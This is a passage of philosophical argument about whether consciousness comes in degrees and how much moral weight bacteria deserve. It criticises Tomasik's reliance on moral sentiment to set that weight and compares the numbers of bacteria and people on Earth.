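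But he can't justify low concern for bacteria by saying they are only slightly conscious. He determines a system's degree of consciousness by how much concern we feel for it, so that argument would be circular. He has to justify the low concern by what bacteria do.

A person who rejects degrees of consciousness could still care about different organisms in much the same proportions as someone who accepts them. She might care very little about a bacterium because she thinks there is only a one in a billion chance that it feels anything. That estimate is based on her evidence, and it doesn't imply that a bacterium that does feel something feels only a billionth of what she does.

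In either case, it matters how small a bacterium's moral weight is. There are roughly 10³⁰ bacteria on Earth and 10¹⁰ people. If a bacterium deserved 10⁻²⁰ times as much concern as a person, all the bacteria together would deserve as much as all of humanity, but at 10⁻³⁰ they would deserve only about as much as one person. Tomasik relies on our moral sentiments to set the value, and nobody's sentiments are precise enough to distinguish 10⁻²⁰ from 10⁻³⁰.
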